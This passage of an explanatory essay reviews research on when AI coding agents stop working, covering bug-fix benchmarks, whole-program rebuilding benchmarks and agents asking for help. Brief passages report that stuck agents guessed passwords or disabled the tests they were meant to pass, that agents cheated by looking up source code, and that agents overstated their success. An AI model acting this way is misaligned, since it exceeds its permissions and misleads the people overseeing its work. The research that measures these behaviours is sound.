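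Someone also has to supply the costs. The release-time formula requires them as inputs. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't, but deciding whether the estimate is low enough to stop still depends on them. A chance of 1.2% may be low enough for a room calendar and far too high for a program that controls an insulin pump.

Neither method counts a feature nobody thought to build, which is a more serious problem for a whole product. In the release-time model, the parameter a includes only the faults that testing would eventually find, so it leaves out a missing cancellation email that no test looks for. A fuzzer could make and cancel bookings until it stopped finding new behaviours, and the app would still send no email. Both methods also leave out qualities that nobody measures. For example, using a confusing calendar can run the same code paths as using a clear one.

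An agent could therefore apply either method correctly and still stop too early on the club's app, with a reassuring number to justify it.

### Satisficing and good-enough software

People often choose without calculating any of this. In 1956 Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for searching until an option meets a set standard, called the aspiration level. Someone selling a car might accept the first offer above a certain price, and lower that price if no such offer arrives within a month. The seller doesn't need to know what the best possible offer would be. Simon argued that people often lack the information or computing power to find the best option. They can either find the best answer to a simplified version of their problem, as the release-time model does, or find a satisfactory answer to a more realistic version.

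Under some conditions, optimal stopping and satisficing lead to the same rule. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, studied language models that repeatedly revise a piece of code. The code scores 0 if it fails its tests and up to 1 if it passes, with higher scores for using less time and memory. Each revision costs c, the harness keeps the best version so far, and a number β represents how much the user values quality relative to money. Another revision is worthwhile if β times the expected improvement in the score exceeds c. The expected improvement shrinks as the score rises, so the best rule is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that stays the same after every revision. This amounts to satisficing, with the aspiration level calculated from costs and gains.

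Hammar and colleagues estimated the costs and typical gains for three models on 50 programming tasks, with ten revisions each. The first three or four revisions produced most of the improvement. On 50 other tasks, the threshold rule balanced quality and cost better than stopping after a fixed number of revisions, for every model and every value of β they tried. But they had tests and a reference solution to score each version against, and they chose β themselves. Someone building the club's app has no such score. The harness could use a cruder aspiration level, such as a passing self-test. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) measured that rule on recorded runs.

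Software developers had a similar debate in the 1990s about "good enough" software. The tester James Bach was a leading advocate of the idea and refined it in *Good Enough Quality* (Bach, 1997). An InformIT article summarises it as the view that quality depends on the situation, and that a team may release a product with bugs if they are the "right" bugs and the benefits are large enough. The same article attacks this view, urging developers to reject the belief that bugs are inevitable and to ridicule "pseudo-economic arguments" for shipping them. The criticism has some force, because a team that is behind schedule can always justify a release by calling its product good enough.

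Setting the standard before work starts, as Scrum teams do with a definition of done, makes this harder. In the interview *Good Enough Software* (Venners, 2003), the programmers Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas stressed that a system's requirements should include its level of quality. A tester's post, Microsoft's *Good Enough*, recommends deciding at the outset, before anyone is attached to a feature, which bugs the team must fix and which can wait. The secretary could tell the agent that double bookings are unacceptable but an ugly calendar is fine for now.

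### What an agent can estimate and what it must ask

Only the client can say how harmful a fault found late would be. An agent can guess that a double booking is worse than a misaligned button, but it cannot know whether the club would lose a paying tenant over a double booking. The client also has to say how harmful a delay would be, how much quality is worth compared with money, and which faults are tolerable.

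Rough answers are often good enough. In the worked example, the best time to stop is after 46 hours, when testing plus the extra cost of late fixes comes to about 330. If the client's estimate of the extra cost of a late fix is twice the true figure, the team tests for 60 hours and the total rises to about 350. If the estimate is half the true figure, the team stops after 32 hours and the total is about 361. So a few approximate answers from the secretary could be more useful than a long calculation based on the agent's own guesses. This holds only for faults that the tests can find.

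The agent is better placed to estimate the technical inputs. It can record how many faults each hour of testing finds, count behaviours it has seen only once, and track what it has spent. Forecasting what it will spend is harder. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) they would use to fix a set of reported bugs. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Part of the difficulty is chance, since one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task.

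The harness can forecast cost better by watching the run. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on records of earlier runs. Before starting, agents gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, but these contained it only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82% for TokenCast's ranges. TokenCast's single best guess at the start was, on average, no better than the strongest rival method's, but during the run its forecasts of the remaining cost had errors about 28% smaller than the strongest rival's. An agent or its harness can therefore update its estimate of the remaining cost as the run proceeds.

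The agent also needs to know how likely its work is to be correct already, since this determines how much further checking could help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents systematically overestimate this likelihood. In its opening example, one agent puts the chance of success at 72% before any code exists, and another puts it at 78% midway through the work. The three models tested succeeded between 22% and 35% of the time. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests one reason. In its tasks, which used business-management software, bad field names and malformed requests produced error messages, but poor business decisions usually didn't, and the agents almost always reported success.

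An overconfident agent that followed the economic rule would undervalue further checking and stop too early. But on small repairs, agents often keep working after the fix is correct, so overconfidence cannot fully explain when they stop. They may not be weighing costs against gains at all.

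## Experiments on bug fixes: agents work on after the fix is correct

Small bug fixes are the easiest tasks for measuring when an agent should have stopped, because researchers have hidden tests for them. Most of the experiments use SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code from before a developer fixed the bug. Some of the hidden tests fail on that old code and must pass after the fix, while others already pass and must keep passing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks, all from Python projects and checked by human reviewers.

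Benchmarks normally score only the patch, or set of code changes, that an agent submits, so they don't measure how early the agent had a correct fix. To measure this, researchers save the patch after every step, run the hidden tests on each saved version once the run is over, and compare the step where the patch first passes with the last step of the run.

### How long agents continue

Cim and colleagues placed a logging program between the harness and the model to save the current patch before each model query. The agent never saw the test results, so the measurement could not affect when it stopped. If the first correct patch appears at step F and the run ends at step S, the agent works for S − F more steps, or (S − F)/S of the run. For example, if the first correct patch appears at step 30 and the run ends at step 50, 40% of the steps come after the fix.

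The table gives medians for solved runs in six of their settings. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Each column's median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row do not combine exactly. GPT-6 Luna's first figure also includes a few runs in which the agent later broke its fix.

| Model | Benchmark | Step of first correct patch | Steps after it | Share of run after it |
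|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |

The harness does not seem to explain the pattern. When Cim and colleagues moved Qwen3-Coder from OpenHands, their main harness, to mini-SWE-agent, the share of Verified tasks it solved fell from 44% to 32%, but the share of steps it took after the fix barely changed, from 35% to 37%. Differences between models are larger. Laguna-XS.2 took more than three times as many steps after a fix as Qwen3-Coder did on the same tasks.

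Most of the steps agents took after the first correct patch were checks. Running tests, writing new test scripts and building the project made up 48% to 63% of these steps, and reading files or reviewing changes made up another 15% to 29%. Further edits to the source code made up only 2% to 6%, except for the model Seed-OSS on a harder benchmark, where they made up 19%.

Even a few more edits can break a correct patch. On the multilingual tasks, 31% of the Laguna-XS.2 runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and then repaired it, and another 8% broke it and never repaired it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which agents had edited the right functions, and found the same problem. In 97 of them, the agent wrote something close to the developers' fix and later overwrote or corrupted it. In five, it wrote a patch identical to the developers'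 fix and then destroyed it. All five patches passed the tests when the researchers submitted them. Five cases in 914 is very few, and the models, such as GPT-5, are now old, but these five agents clearly had a correct answer and did not recognise it.

### What a stopping rule could save

Cim and colleagues found the ideal stopping point using the hidden tests, which an agent cannot see. *Done, But Still Working* examines how close a rule can come to that point using only what the agent sees. Its researchers collected about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks, using mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, a harness with its own editing tools and a review step before submission. They recovered the patch after each command, mostly by rerunning the recorded commands, and scored the patches with the hidden tests.

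A rule that only ends a run doesn't change what the agent does before the stop, so one recorded run shows both what the agent would have submitted under the rule and what it submitted without it. Comparing the two removes most of the chance variation. For one rule, the researchers calculated that this comparison would need 56 tasks to detect a change of two percentage points in the share of tasks solved, while running the agent separately with and without the rule would need about 1,200.

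They define the value of a run as

U = λQ − cost

where Q is 1 if the submitted patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails, and λ is the value of a solved task. They measure both λ and the cost in tokens. A new input token counts as 1, an output token as 4, and an input token that the server has already processed and cached as 0.1 in the main results. Stopping early always saves cost, so it is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a correct patch by too much. How much is too much depends on λ, so the researchers report savings and solved tasks separately.

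They first worked out the most that any rule could save without losing a solved task. Among rules that stop when a self-test passes, the best one with hindsight would submit at the first passing self-test where the patch was correct, and would choose the cheapest available option if it never was. This would save 25% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent, but at most 5% for models that rarely ran the project's tests successfully.

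A rule that could stop a run after any command would save 73% to 90%. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it would save 75%, with 39 points from stopping as soon as the patch was correct and 36 from giving up at once on the 30% of runs that never succeeded. The saving from giving up early looks hard to achieve. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs and found that early steps gave almost no indication of which attempts at the same task would fail. In nearly every configuration tested, letting a run continue solved more tasks at lower average cost than restarting it.

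The simplest practical rule is to submit the patch the first time the agent's own tests pass. With Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, this rule saved 24% to 31% of the cost across task sets, but on one set the solve rate fell by 3.9 percentage points. A more cautious rule, "twice passed", ends the run when the agent's tests pass a second time with no change to the patch in between. On 386 new runs, it saved 23% of the cost and the solve rate fell by 1.0 percentage point.

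Before those runs, the researchers had decided to call the rule safe only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than two points. It did not, so they could not establish that the rule preserves quality (in statistical terms, non-inferiority). The rule had passed this test in an earlier analysis, which found no loss. The researchers then discovered that their scoring had left out some of the agents' changes. Correcting this changed the result by as much as the effect they were trying to measure, and the rule no longer passed.

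### Why the same rule suits some agents better than others

The number of solved tasks lost to a rule depends on what the agent would have done if it had continued. *Done, But Still Working* expresses this as an identity:

ΔQ = −r · u · δ

Here ΔQ is the change in the share of tasks solved, r is the share of runs that the rule stops, and u is the share of those stopped runs in which the agent would have changed the patch afterwards. δ is the net repair per changed patch, which is the number of wrong patches that later work would have fixed minus the number of correct ones it would have broken, all divided by the number of changed patches.

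In an invented example, a rule stops 120 of 200 runs, so r is 0.6. If those runs had continued, the agent would have changed the patch in 24 of them, so u is 0.2. Five of the changes would have fixed a wrong patch, two would have broken a correct one, and 17 would not have affected whether the patch passed. The net repair is 3 in 24, so δ is 0.125. The rule therefore changes the share of tasks solved by −0.6 × 0.2 × 0.125 = −0.015, a loss of 1.5 percentage points, or three of the 200 tasks.

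The formula is only an accounting identity, but it explains why the twice-passed rule lowered the share of tasks Qwen3.6-27B solved by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. The net repair per change, δ, was almost the same, at 0.08 and 0.07. But in SWE-agent, the agent went on to change its patch in 40% of the runs the rule would have stopped, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative because its later changes broke more patches than they fixed. The rule cut its cost by 13.5% and raised the share of tasks it solved by 0.9 points.

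A developer can measure r and u from ordinary runs, but measuring δ requires hidden tests or some other way to tell which patches are correct. Without this, a developer can see how often an agent changes its decision after a passing test, but not whether the change was right.

### Asking the agent, asking a fresh judge, and training

The researchers also tested whether Qwen3.6-27B could decide for itself when to submit. At its first passing self-test, they asked it whether it would submit now. It chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. Yet its patch already passed the hidden tests in 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, depending on the set of tasks.

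This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it may seem. The model mostly ignored the question and issued its next test command, so it may not have considered the question. Submitting every time would also have been a mistake, because 28% to 39% of the patches it kept working on were wrong. The result does show that this model's answer was useless as a stopping signal, since acting on it changed the cost by less than 1%.

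A separate instance of the same model was a better judge than the agent. It saw only the bug report, the current patch, and the command and output of the passing test. Ending each run at the judge's first "yes" saved 14.0% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent, and the share of tasks solved fell by 0.5 points. The twice-passed rule saved 20.8% on the same runs with the same loss, though both losses were calculated with the scoring used before the correction. The judge was too cautious, asking for more work on 160 of the 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. For this model, counting passed tests worked better than asking either the agent or a separate judge.

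Changing the prompt helped less. Mini-SWE-agent's standard prompt includes a step for testing edge cases before submitting. The researchers replaced that step with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Cost fell by only 8.4%, so the standard prompt was not the main cause of the extra checking.

Training worked better. In a method they call stop distillation, the researchers cut the agent's own recorded runs at the point where the twice-passed rule would have stopped them, then trained the model to submit at that point and to continue as before at earlier ones. They repeated the training with six random seeds and tested the models on 256 other tasks with no rule in the harness. On average, the trained agents cost 30% less to run and solved 1.2 percentage points fewer tasks. Individual seeds ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2, so again the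 researchers could not rule out a loss of more than two points.

The agent had learned more than to stop sooner. When the researchers trained it to stop at random earlier points, it gave up almost immediately and solved 2.2% of the tasks. But it had learned to copy a counting rule rather than to recognise a correct patch. In SWE-agent, the researchers also trained it to stop at the first passing self-test where the hidden tests confirmed the patch. That agent solved 4.5 points fewer tasks than the untrained one, while an agent trained on the twice-passed rule solved 3.2 points fewer. The comparison covers only 78 tasks, but it gives no sign that the agent could learn to tell real successes from false ones using what it sees during a run.

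### How much of the extra work is waste

Some of the extra checking is reasonable, because a passing self-test is a poor guide to whether the hidden tests will pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, the hidden tests rejected the patch in about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed. Even when the agent had run the very file or module that held the hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed. (The hidden versions include tests that the agent's copy lacks.)

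Tests that the agent writes itself can be weaker still. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a model's tests on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect patches. Only 26.8% of the patches that passed were correct, and special training raised this to 41.7%. These figures depend on how many incorrect patches the collection contained, so they do not measure the error rate in ordinary use. The agent may miss the same case in both the fix and the tests, as with the booking app's overlap test. *ExecCritic* (2026) also points out this risk.

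*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined runs by 18 stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only runs that ended with a correct patch. In 62% of the runs where the agent's own tests all passed at some point, the agent kept editing afterwards. The patch from that first full pass already satisfied the hidden tests 97.3% of the time. That figure overstates how reliable a passing self-test is, because the study left out every run in which the agent's tests passed on a wrong patch that stayed wrong.

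The agent therefore has good reason to doubt its patch, but its extra work seldom resolves that doubt. With Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a wrong patch, but only 2% to 6% went on to reach a correct one. In SWE-agent, 7% to 9% did. More checking of the same kind tends to miss the same mistakes, and Mohsin and colleagues found that asking an agent to check its own work repeatedly did not help. It solved 36.8% of the tasks, compared with 37.8% for a procedure that made a single attempt and used less than a quarter of the steps.

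Whether the few repairs justify the extra tokens depends on the value of a solved task. In SWE-agent, waiting for one more passing test, up to the fourth, raised the share of tasks solved by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points each time. Each additional solved task took the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.4 million input tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, on one set of 178 tasks, waiting beyond the first passing test barely changed the number solved.

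Some of the later work also produces tests, which the hidden tests do not score. Goel and colleagues found that more than four in five successful patches changed a test file. In about half of the patches whose tests they could trace, the agent wrote all the tests after its last necessary code edit. To find out whether such tests were useful, they planted small bugs in the repaired code. The agents' tests caught 68% of these bugs, compared with 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A maintainer might want these tests, even though the steps that produced them count as late.

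An agent's patch can also pass the hidden tests while part of the fix is missing. Goel and colleagues removed one block of code at a time from the developers' own fixes, and for a third of the blocks, the benchmark's tests still passed. Yet removing those blocks changed the program's behaviour in 84% of the cases they checked. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 484 patches that passed their tasks' tests but failed when researchers ran a counterexample. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct or that a project's maintainers would accept it.

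For these reasons, the 35% to 60% reported by Cim and colleagues is better read as the most that perfect stopping could save than as an estimate of waste. The results for the twice-passed rule suggest that a simple rule can save around a fifth of the cost for some agents, with a small loss in quality, but very little for others. Removing checks altogether would be risky. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies 122 successful runs as "lucky passes". In 19 of them, the agent found a fix within eight steps and submitted it without testing anything, so those runs look efficient only because the fix happened to be right.

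### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

If a reported bug has already been fixed, an agent should leave the code unchanged. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks after applying the developers' fixes. The agents could see each project's history, including the change that had fixed the bug. The five models still changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests and documentation.

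The wording of the request made a large difference. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug first, then either fix it or leave the code alone, it correctly made no change in 80.5% of cases, up from 65%. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 60.5% to 88.5%. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug without mentioning that they could leave the code alone did not help, and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. This suggests that agents make some unnecessary edits because they believe the task requires an edit, not because they fail to see that the code works.

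But the better instruction also made agents leave broken code alone more often. In 150 other trials, the researchers first applied a wrong fix, so the bug still needed fixing. With the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 71% of these trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With the new instruction, these figures rose to 81% and 94%. These trials used harder tasks, and the two models could solve only about a quarter of them even when starting from the original code, so the difficulty of the bugs may explain part of the failure.

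### Bugs the agent cannot fix

Sometimes an agent should stop because it cannot make progress without help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 102 repair tasks that were solvable until the researchers interfered with the agent's environment. For example, they made the source files read-only, removed a package the project needed, or made the environment fail twice and then recover. They also had control tasks with no fault. They recorded 19,371 runs across eight models, each up to 80 steps long.

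For each lasting fault, they defined in advance what an agent had to observe before it could reasonably conclude that it was stuck. With write-protected files, for instance, the agent had to see an edit fail and then either find that it did not own the files or fail to change their permissions. An agent persists too long if it continues long after that point, and gives up too soon if it asks for help before it has the evidence or before it has retried a temporary fault. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also lists stopping too late and stopping too early among ten types of agent failure.

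When agents could not make progress without outside help, they had enough evidence to recognize this in 98.6% of runs, at about the eighth step on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued until they hit a limit. A few agents tried to get past the obstacle by guessing passwords or disabling the tests they were supposed to pass.

The agents could already end a run honestly by reporting that they could not verify a repair. Adding a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it, still cut the average number of further calls from 39 to 17.5 and the share of runs that hit a limit from 34% to 6.7%. The share of runs with at least one unsafe request after the agents had found the evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Because the researchers added the tool and the instructions together, the experiment does not show which mattered more.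 The agents found the evidence just as early as before but acted on it differently.

The effect varied greatly between models. With the tool, the share of Kimi K2.5's runs that hit a limit fell by 73 percentage points, while Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only a fifth of the runs where it needed to. For that model, Chen and colleagues tried a monitor in the harness that detected the pattern of failures and prompted the model to review what work was still possible. On a separate set of tasks, the model asked for help in 43% of blocked runs with the monitor, up from 16%. When a script removed the obstacle after each accepted request, the agent solved 22% of the blocked tasks, up from 8%. Its results on tasks with no fault hardly changed.

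Making it easier to ask for help also led some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs with the tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help without having written any code, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. The agent had no way to know this, and if the same kind of failure was permanent, the experiment counted giving up as correct after only three failed calls in a row. The researchers describe these thresholds as rules of the experiment, not as general limits on how often it is useful to retry.

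An agent that asks for help at the right time may still leave out information the recipient needs. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 3,149 requests without seeing which model had written each one, and rated 74% as giving the recipient enough information to act. It rated requests from GPT-5.6 Terra highest, so the comparison between models may be biased. In nearly all the requests, the agent explained what was blocking it and what help it needed, but in 36% it did not fully describe its progress, such as which edits it had saved, what it had checked and what remained.

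## Experiments on whole programs: agents stop with much still missing

Unlike an agent fixing a bug in a working project, an agent building a whole program starts with an empty folder, so whatever it fails to think of will be missing. Researchers can still score the result with hidden tests if they ask the agent to copy an existing program.

### Rebuilding 200 programs

To build ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compiled 200 open-source projects and gave the agent only each project's executable, which it could run but not read, and its user documentation. The agent had to write source code and a build script for a program that behaved the same way. It could use any programming language but had no internet access. When the researchers allowed internet access in a side experiment, a panel of model judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models, mostly because the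 agent had looked up the original source code. The projects range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video processor FFmpeg. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million.

A separate agent produced the hidden tests by exploring each original program, including its source code, and recording how the program responded to many inputs. It checked which lines of source code the tests reached and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. The researchers then discarded any test that the original did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, the agent's tests reached 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

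The benchmark is a fair test of completeness in one important respect, because the agent could in principle have discovered everything that the tests required. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation, and the agent could also run the original program.

The researchers ran nine models in mini-SWE-agent and counted a program as solved only if it passed every test. No program did, so the table shows how many came close.

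| Model | Average model calls per program | Average cost | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93 | $3.81 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 | $11.38 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 475 | $27.09 | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 124 | $0.80 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | $1.51 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | $0.33 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | $0.33 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18 | $0.04 | 0% |
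| GPT 5 mini | 15 | $0.03 | 0% |

Limits on time and steps explain little of this, because agents ended almost every run themselves. Nearly all the other runs reached the six-hour time limit, 29 with Claude Opus 4.6 and five with Sonnet 4.6. With each of the other seven models, the agent ended all 200 runs itself.

### How the agents spent their effort

The amount of work before submission varied enormously. The median run took 17 commands with GPT 5.4, 92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 157 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 868 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. (One model call can contain several commands, so these figures differ from the calls in the table.)

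GPT 5.4 typically wrote almost all of its final code in a single turn. In 39.5% of its runs, it never modified a file after creating it. In those runs, it either found nothing wrong with its first draft or did not act on what it found. Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually, modifying existing files 18.3 times per run on average, compared with 1.2 for GPT 5.4. Its largest single edit typically produced less than half of the final code.

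Longer runs did not reliably produce better programs. Sonnet 4.6 made about five times as many calls as Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much, yet came close to finishing only about half as many programs. An agent can stop too early after fifteen steps or after hundreds.

Yang and colleagues also compared the 207 submissions that passed at least 75% of their tests with the human-written source code for the same programs. The median submission had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. With the four models they examined more closely, agents wrote only 10% to 29% as many functions as the original developers, and their functions were longer.

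A shorter program isn't necessarily less complete. Agents chose Python for 36% of runs, and Python programs tend to need fewer lines than C or Go programs. Still, a maintainer might consider a program in one or two large files unfinished even if it passed every test. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass them all and be too slow to use.

### Progress since May

Yang and colleagues published these results on 6 May 2026, and they were out of date within a week. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task. It did so at two effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. On 11 May, Yang and colleagues' leaderboard showed that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had solved one of the 200 programs (0.5%). It passed at least 95% of the tests on 27 programs (13.5%), compared with six for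 Opus 4.7.

By July, agents could reproduce most of what most of these programs do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model passed an average of 83% of hidden tests after one session. After four more sessions, each starting with an empty context window and the code left by the previous session, the average was 93%. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 80% to 90%, and Claude Mythos 5 from 84% to 93%.

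These averages cannot be compared with the share of programs solved, because a program with the median 770 tests would still fail about 54 of them at a 93% pass rate. Anthropic also left out 34 programs because the original versions passed less than 90% of the tests in Anthropic's set-up, which it attributes to unreliable tests. Unreliable tests may therefore have caused some of the failures in other experiments.

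Early scores for Claude Fable 5 are harder to interpret because independent results may reflect the work of an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked some of the independent testers' prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and a chart of these fallbacks shows a rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

### Very long tasks with visible tests

Agents have worked for much longer on a related benchmark, MirrorCode, and finished some large programs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, language interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent has to rebuild each program without its source code, and the copy's output must match the original's exactly. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI uses the 15 medium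 and large programs, asks for each in two programming languages (usually Go and Ada), and runs each of the resulting 30 tasks three times.

Unlike ProgramBench, MirrorCode gives the agent some tests to run as it works. The agent receives an executable, its documentation and tests that demonstrate the intended behaviour, but other tests that it never sees also count towards its score (Epoch AI, 2026).

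In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. In one of these results, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program on its own, according to Epoch AI's report, quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. In the full benchmark, Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251, according to *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). METR and Epoch AI estimate that a person would need two to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

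The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run was on a single task and cost $2,600.

Opus 4.7 was tested on both benchmarks. On ProgramBench, it spent an average of $3.81 per program and never reached the six-hour limit, so it could have worked longer. On MirrorCode, it worked for 14 hours on at least one task and finished it. The visible tests may explain the difference, because each failing test shows the agent something specific that it has not yet done.

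This comparison is only suggestive, because it sets one successful run beside an average of 200, and the programs and budgets also differed. A cleaner experiment would give agents some of the ProgramBench tests, change nothing else, and record whether they work longer and pass more of the remaining tests.

MirrorCode may also be weak evidence about ordinary software work. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, someone from METR wrote that the tasks had turned out less representative than those METR already used. Few clients can give an agent both a working copy of the program they want and tests for it, and those who can would often not need a new program.

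### Building from a written brief

Some benchmarks replace the original program with a written specification. SlopCode Bench, for example, gives the agent a specification in stages and requires it to extend its own earlier code at each stage. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page lists 36 problems with 196 stages, or checkpoints, and results for 34 combinations of model and harness.

Orlanski works through one of these problems, a server that runs commands on request. The first stage requires the basic service and usage statistics. Later stages add the return of output files, structured input files, chains of commands, a cache and persistent working environments. At the third stage, Codex passed 100 of 103 tests and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 93. At the last stage, Codex passed 69 of 70 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68. Neither agent passed every test in any of the five stages for which Orlanski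 gives counts, though both usually came close.

The full leaderboard shows the same pattern with newer models. GPT-6 Astra in Codex has a "core" score of 69% and a "strict" score of 16%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code has 74% and 14%. It appears that the core score covers only the tests of a stage's central behaviour and the strict score requires the agent to pass everything. If so, these agents usually build the main part of the specified program but seldom finish the rest.

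Omissions do not explain the whole gap between the two scores. Both agents get about 30% on an intermediate score, which seems to judge each stage without the tests carried over from earlier ones. If so, roughly half of the stages that pass their own tests fail when the earlier tests are included. The agent may have got something wrong in an earlier stage or broken it later.

These specifications are far more detailed than the club's paragraph about room bookings. Orlanski's example specifies the web addresses at which the server must accept requests. Yang and colleagues observe that many earlier benchmarks for building software from scratch go further and give the agent function headers to fill in, so the agent can see from an empty function that something is missing. To score the club's app with tests written in advance, someone would first have to settle the choices that the paragraph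 leaves open. The brief would then no longer be open, because the app would have to match those choices.

### Why agents stop late on repairs and early on programs

An agent's own checks can cover only the behaviour that it thought to build. Suppose that s is the share of the required behaviour that the agent attempted, and q is the share of its attempts that work. The completeness of the program is then

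C = s × q

The agent's tests measure q, the share of attempted behaviours that work, but not s, the share of required behaviours that the agent attempted. For example, if a program has 100 required behaviours, an agent might attempt 80 and get 70 right. If it tests all 80 and repairs every failure, its pass rate rises from 87.5% to 100%, but the program is still only 80% complete, and more tests of those 80 behaviours can't raise that figure.

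When an agent repairs a bug in an existing project, s is close to 1 from the start, so only q is in doubt. The agent can always find another check to run, and it tends to keep working after the patch is correct. In a new program, s may be low even when no check fails, so the agent tends to stop once the parts it has built seem to work.

ProgramBench does not test this explanation directly, since a hidden test can fail because a feature is missing or built wrongly. The agents could learn what was required, so a lack of information cannot be the explanation. The documentation listed the commands and options, and for the four models that the researchers examined closely, between 23% and 34% of actions involved running or inspecting the original program. An agent could have turned the documentation into a checklist and compared its copy with the original, item by item. If s was low, the agent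 either didn't make such a list or didn't finish working through it.

Part of the contrast between repairs and whole programs comes from how researchers measure stopping. A run can stop late only if it has already reached a correct result. No ProgramBench run in the May experiment did, so every voluntary submission counts as early. The bug-fix figures have the opposite bias, because the medians for late stops cover only solved runs and leave out repairs where the agent stopped too early. In the experiments by Cim and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder failed on more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and any of those runs that ended with the agent submitting a wrong patch stopped too early.

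A simpler description fits both sets of results: agents' effort seems to grow much more slowly than the size of the job. GPT-6 Luna took about 15 steps in a typical successful bug fix, while GPT 5.4 took an average of 16 model calls to rebuild an entire program. Claude Haiku 5.5 took about 19 steps on a fix, and the older Haiku 4.5 took 124 calls on a program. These are different models in different harnesses, and one call can produce a few lines or a thousand. But a program of several thousand lines is hundreds of times larger than most repairs, and none of these agents increased its effort by nearly that much. The same amount of work would then be more than enough for a small repair but far too little for a whole program.

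Claude Opus 5 comes closest to showing both errors, stopping too early and stopping too late, in one model. Besides ProgramBench, Anthropic tested it on FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. Its score fell at the highest effort settings because it made more changes than the task required, such as unrequested code cleanup. A short instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered most of the loss. On whole programs, however, the model left 17% of the hidden tests failing after its first session. Making unrequested edits resembles stopping late, because the agent keeps finding things to do in existing code, but the two are not quite the same.

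### Other explanations for early stops

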